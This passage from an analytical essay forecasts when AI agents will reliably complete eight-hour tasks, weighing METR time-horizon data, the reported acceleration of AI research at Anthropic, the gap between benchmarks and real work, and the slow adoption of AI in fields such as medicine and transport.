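The date when AI reaches an eight-hour horizon also depends heavily on which tasks count. On METR's chart, the best 80% horizon was about four hours in early 2026, one doubling short of eight, so 2030 looks very late for tasks like those. On the work that OpenAI's researchers give their agents, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes in October.

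The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has forecast some of the fastest progress. According to Naam, in the group's fast scenario from 2025, *AI 2027*, agents would by now complete software tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 they would complete tasks that take more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. In April 2026, the group's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the time horizons METR measures were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

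According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically.

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, while Gartner's forecast that agents will make 15% of routine work decisions by 2028 is about how much AI will be used. Neither kind covers how well people will catch the agents' mistakes, so even a perfectly accurate forecast would leave part of the claim untested.

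### From sixteen minutes to eight hours

The 80% horizon on real work has to double about 4.9 times to grow 30-fold, from 16 minutes to eight hours. If we count from October 2026, the date it reaches eight hours depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Eight-hour tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months, as on METR's newest tasks | Spring 2028 |
| 7 months, METR's trend since 2019 | August 2029 |
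| About 8 months | Start of 2030 |
| About 10 months | End of 2030 |
| 12 months | Late 2031 |

The superforecasters' 2028 therefore matches METR's recent pace, and the experts' 2030 allows for doublings more than twice as slow.

This calculation assumes that the pace stays constant for years and that 16 minutes is the right starting point. Starting from Naam's figure for Google, 9 minutes, would add almost one more doubling. The calculation also uses research at OpenAI as a stand-in for work in hospitals, freight companies and schools, which may start further behind.

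The biggest assumption is that horizons grow as fast on real work as on benchmarks. Logistic curves fitted to OpenAI's success rates put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which implies a doubling time of about a year and a half. At that pace, the 80% horizon would not reach eight hours until 2034.

That date is extremely sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the same method would put the 80% horizon at 24 minutes, because the curve would be steeper and success would rise faster as tasks got shorter. The doubling time would fall to under eight months, and the forecast would move about five years earlier, to mid-2029, even though agents had done worse on long tasks. The published rates are too coarse to choose between these dates.

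Even if forecasts of when agents will reach 80% success are correct, agents would reach that level well before they could make critical decisions alone. An agent that prepares 50 discharge plans a week at 80% success gets ten of them wrong. If agents fail at a constant rate, one with an eight-hour horizon at 80% success has a horizon of only about 22 minutes at 99%. Extending the 99% horizon to eight hours would take another four and a half doublings, or three more years if each takes eight months. On the flatter curve that fits OpenAI's October results, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes, and extending it to eight hours would take seven more doublings.

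If people made the critical decisions, the agent would not need to be 99% reliable at everything, but it would still have to be very reliable at referring those decisions to them.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most important recent evidence for rapid progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including computing power, staffing, staff surveys and test scores for unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

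The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages quoted on the blog thezvi. The clearest published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that an earlier estimate of 1.7 left out the newest unreleased models.

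If the same acceleration carried over to real work and cut the doubling time for task length from eight months to four, AI systems would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by the middle of 2028 instead of the start of 2030. But METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to grade, and the size of the speed-up is uncertain even on those tasks.

- Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, reports Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore be a company catching up with its rivals.
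- Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, for a different reason. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to produce a one-off jump, and that the jump makes the later trend look steeper than it is.

Ord's objection is about the published scores. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that those scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish.

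Outsiders cannot judge that reply, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. Both reasons are believable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

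### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than by making major contributions alone. In informal polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

What AI can do by 2030 depends partly on what is causing the acceleration. If better AI speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If the acceleration instead comes mainly from spending, it will last only as long as companies can keep increasing their budgets.

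Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is below half. He uses a model in which progress depends on research labour *L*, from people or AI, and on the computing power *C* available for experiments:

progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

If AI doubles a company's effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by about 46%. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, the rate of progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy that extra computing power, since otherwise they would produce more ideas than they could test.

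METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, the computing power used to build the models, as the cause of the speed-up. Tadepalli does not dispute the speed-up, but he is concerned with the computing power for research. Rodriguez says he had earlier checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

METR saw nothing likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, whether a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms. But its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Twelve months is also a small part of the period up to 2030.

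The report nevertheless changed some forecasters' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Rodriguez says Greenblatt now calls the report a big update towards expecting superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. On these views, the claim about 2030 probably understates what AI will be able to do, whereas sceptics think it overstates it. AI would be able to do far more than routine work well before 2030, and the difficult part would be keeping people in charge of critical decisions.

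### Why real work may improve more slowly

Naam accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but doubts that benchmark scores predict what agents can do at work. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete 30- to 40-hour tasks on their own. Naam also calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

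A fixed gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would only postpone the date. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, which take about two years at 3.6 months each. Naam partly concedes this when he notes how quickly exponential growth closes such gaps. His more serious argument is that the gap is widening, because real-work horizons are growing more slowly. If that continues, extrapolations from METR's chart will become less useful every year. But his comparison covers only June to October, and small changes in OpenAI's success rates can change the trend completely.

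Independent evidence also suggests a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. The results reflect the standards of a single small organisation, but it did test the newest models.

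One likely reason is how companies train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction or deciding whether a patient with mild symptoms can wait six weeks.

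For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

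OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness. TechRadar reports that the company's agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). One researcher thought he was still better than AI at picking promising ideas, but was not at all confident that this would last.

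Those who expect rapid progress have two good replies. The first is that benchmarks can also understate progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster than before, even as AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The second is that agents need only enough judgement to know when to stop and ask in order to take over most routine work.

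Progress at OpenAI also shows no clear sign of slowing. iXBT reports that the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points, so 16.4 points a year implies a doubling every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's latest estimate. Forecasters therefore disagree more about how much of the improvement reaches ordinary work than about how fast benchmark performance is improving.

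### How long adoption takes

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products and getting people and organisations to adopt them, and expect each stage to have its own limits on how fast it can move. Factories needed almost 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

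Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors can kill. Their example is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but when researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of cases. After a failure like this, hospitals have good reason to run their own trials before trusting a new product.

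Adoption figures for 2026 give some support to both sides. In August, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%, meaning that many companies were expanding their use without a measurable return.

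The US Census Bureau asks a much broader range of firms whether they use AI at all. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share that did rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, just under half of American firms would be using AI at the end of 2030, though adoption seldom follows a straight line. The share of workers affected could be much higher, because large firms employ far more people than small ones. But a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, so the figures don't show how many firms have agents working alone.

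Most of the delay in safety-critical fields comes after a system has shown that it can do the work:

- **Trials and licensing.** The Swedish MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result, on cancers found between screenings, in January 2026. An agent that first became good enough in mid-2028 and needed an equally long trial would have its result in early 2033. Rules written for people add further delays. Aurora and Waymo asked to replace warning triangles in early 2023 and got a lasting exemption only in October 2026.
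- **Liability.** Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and a new kind of agent has none. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A clinic whose insurer adopts them has to find other cover or get the developer to accept liability, as the makers of the diabetic eye test did.
- **Procurement.** A hospital that replaces its main software every seven years will, on average, be three and a half years from its next purchase when a better product appears. Public bodies usually also have to specify what they want and invite competing bids, which is awkward for a product that changes every few months.

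The diabetic eye test shows how slow the last stage can be. The FDA authorised it in 2018, and American insurers had a standard billing code for tests of this kind from 2021. Wu and colleagues searched a very large database of insurance claims up to mid-2023 and found about 15,000 for AI tests for diabetic eye disease. The database does not cover every patient, but that is a small number for a country where about 38 million people have diabetes. The product had already passed its trial, so capability was not the obstacle.

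Faster research at AI companies does little to shorten these stages. If a model arrives in 2027 instead of 2029, testing whether it helps patients live longer still takes the same number of years. Better AI might even slow adoption for a while if new versions keep making trials of the old ones obsolete.

But some uses can skip stages, and some stages can overlap. An agent that books appointments needs no medical licence, and a supplier can add it to software the hospital already has, without a new purchase. Utah suspended rules, instead of rewriting them, to let an AI system work on prescription renewals. Governments can also move faster when they want to, as American road regulators did in 2026. Adoption is therefore likely to be very uneven, with agents spreading through offices and call centres years before they do comparable work on hospital wards.

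### How earlier forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts of benchmark results have tended to be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By March, the estimate for one new model was about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. Horizons on METR's newer set of tasks are now about a working week, but because the tasks are different, these results can't be used to check her prediction exactly.

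Forecasts of an imminent slowdown have done worse. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that growth would probably level off. The next model released was well above the predicted curve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The post accepts that exponential growth always ends, but argues that forecasters can't predict when unless they understand what drives it, such as spending on computing power. FRI has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

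*AI 2027* has a mixed record. It predicted that AI would double the pace of AI research in early 2027, and if METR is right about Anthropic, that happened several months early. It also predicted that agents would by now be doing tasks of several months on their own, but they are far from that on real work and still some way off on METR's tests.

Predictions about deployment have often been much too optimistic. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, AI outperforms radiologists on some images, but at least one radiologist still reads every scan in the MASAI design. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year. Waymo, which has driverless cars in regular service, had about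 3,000 vehicles in February 2026.
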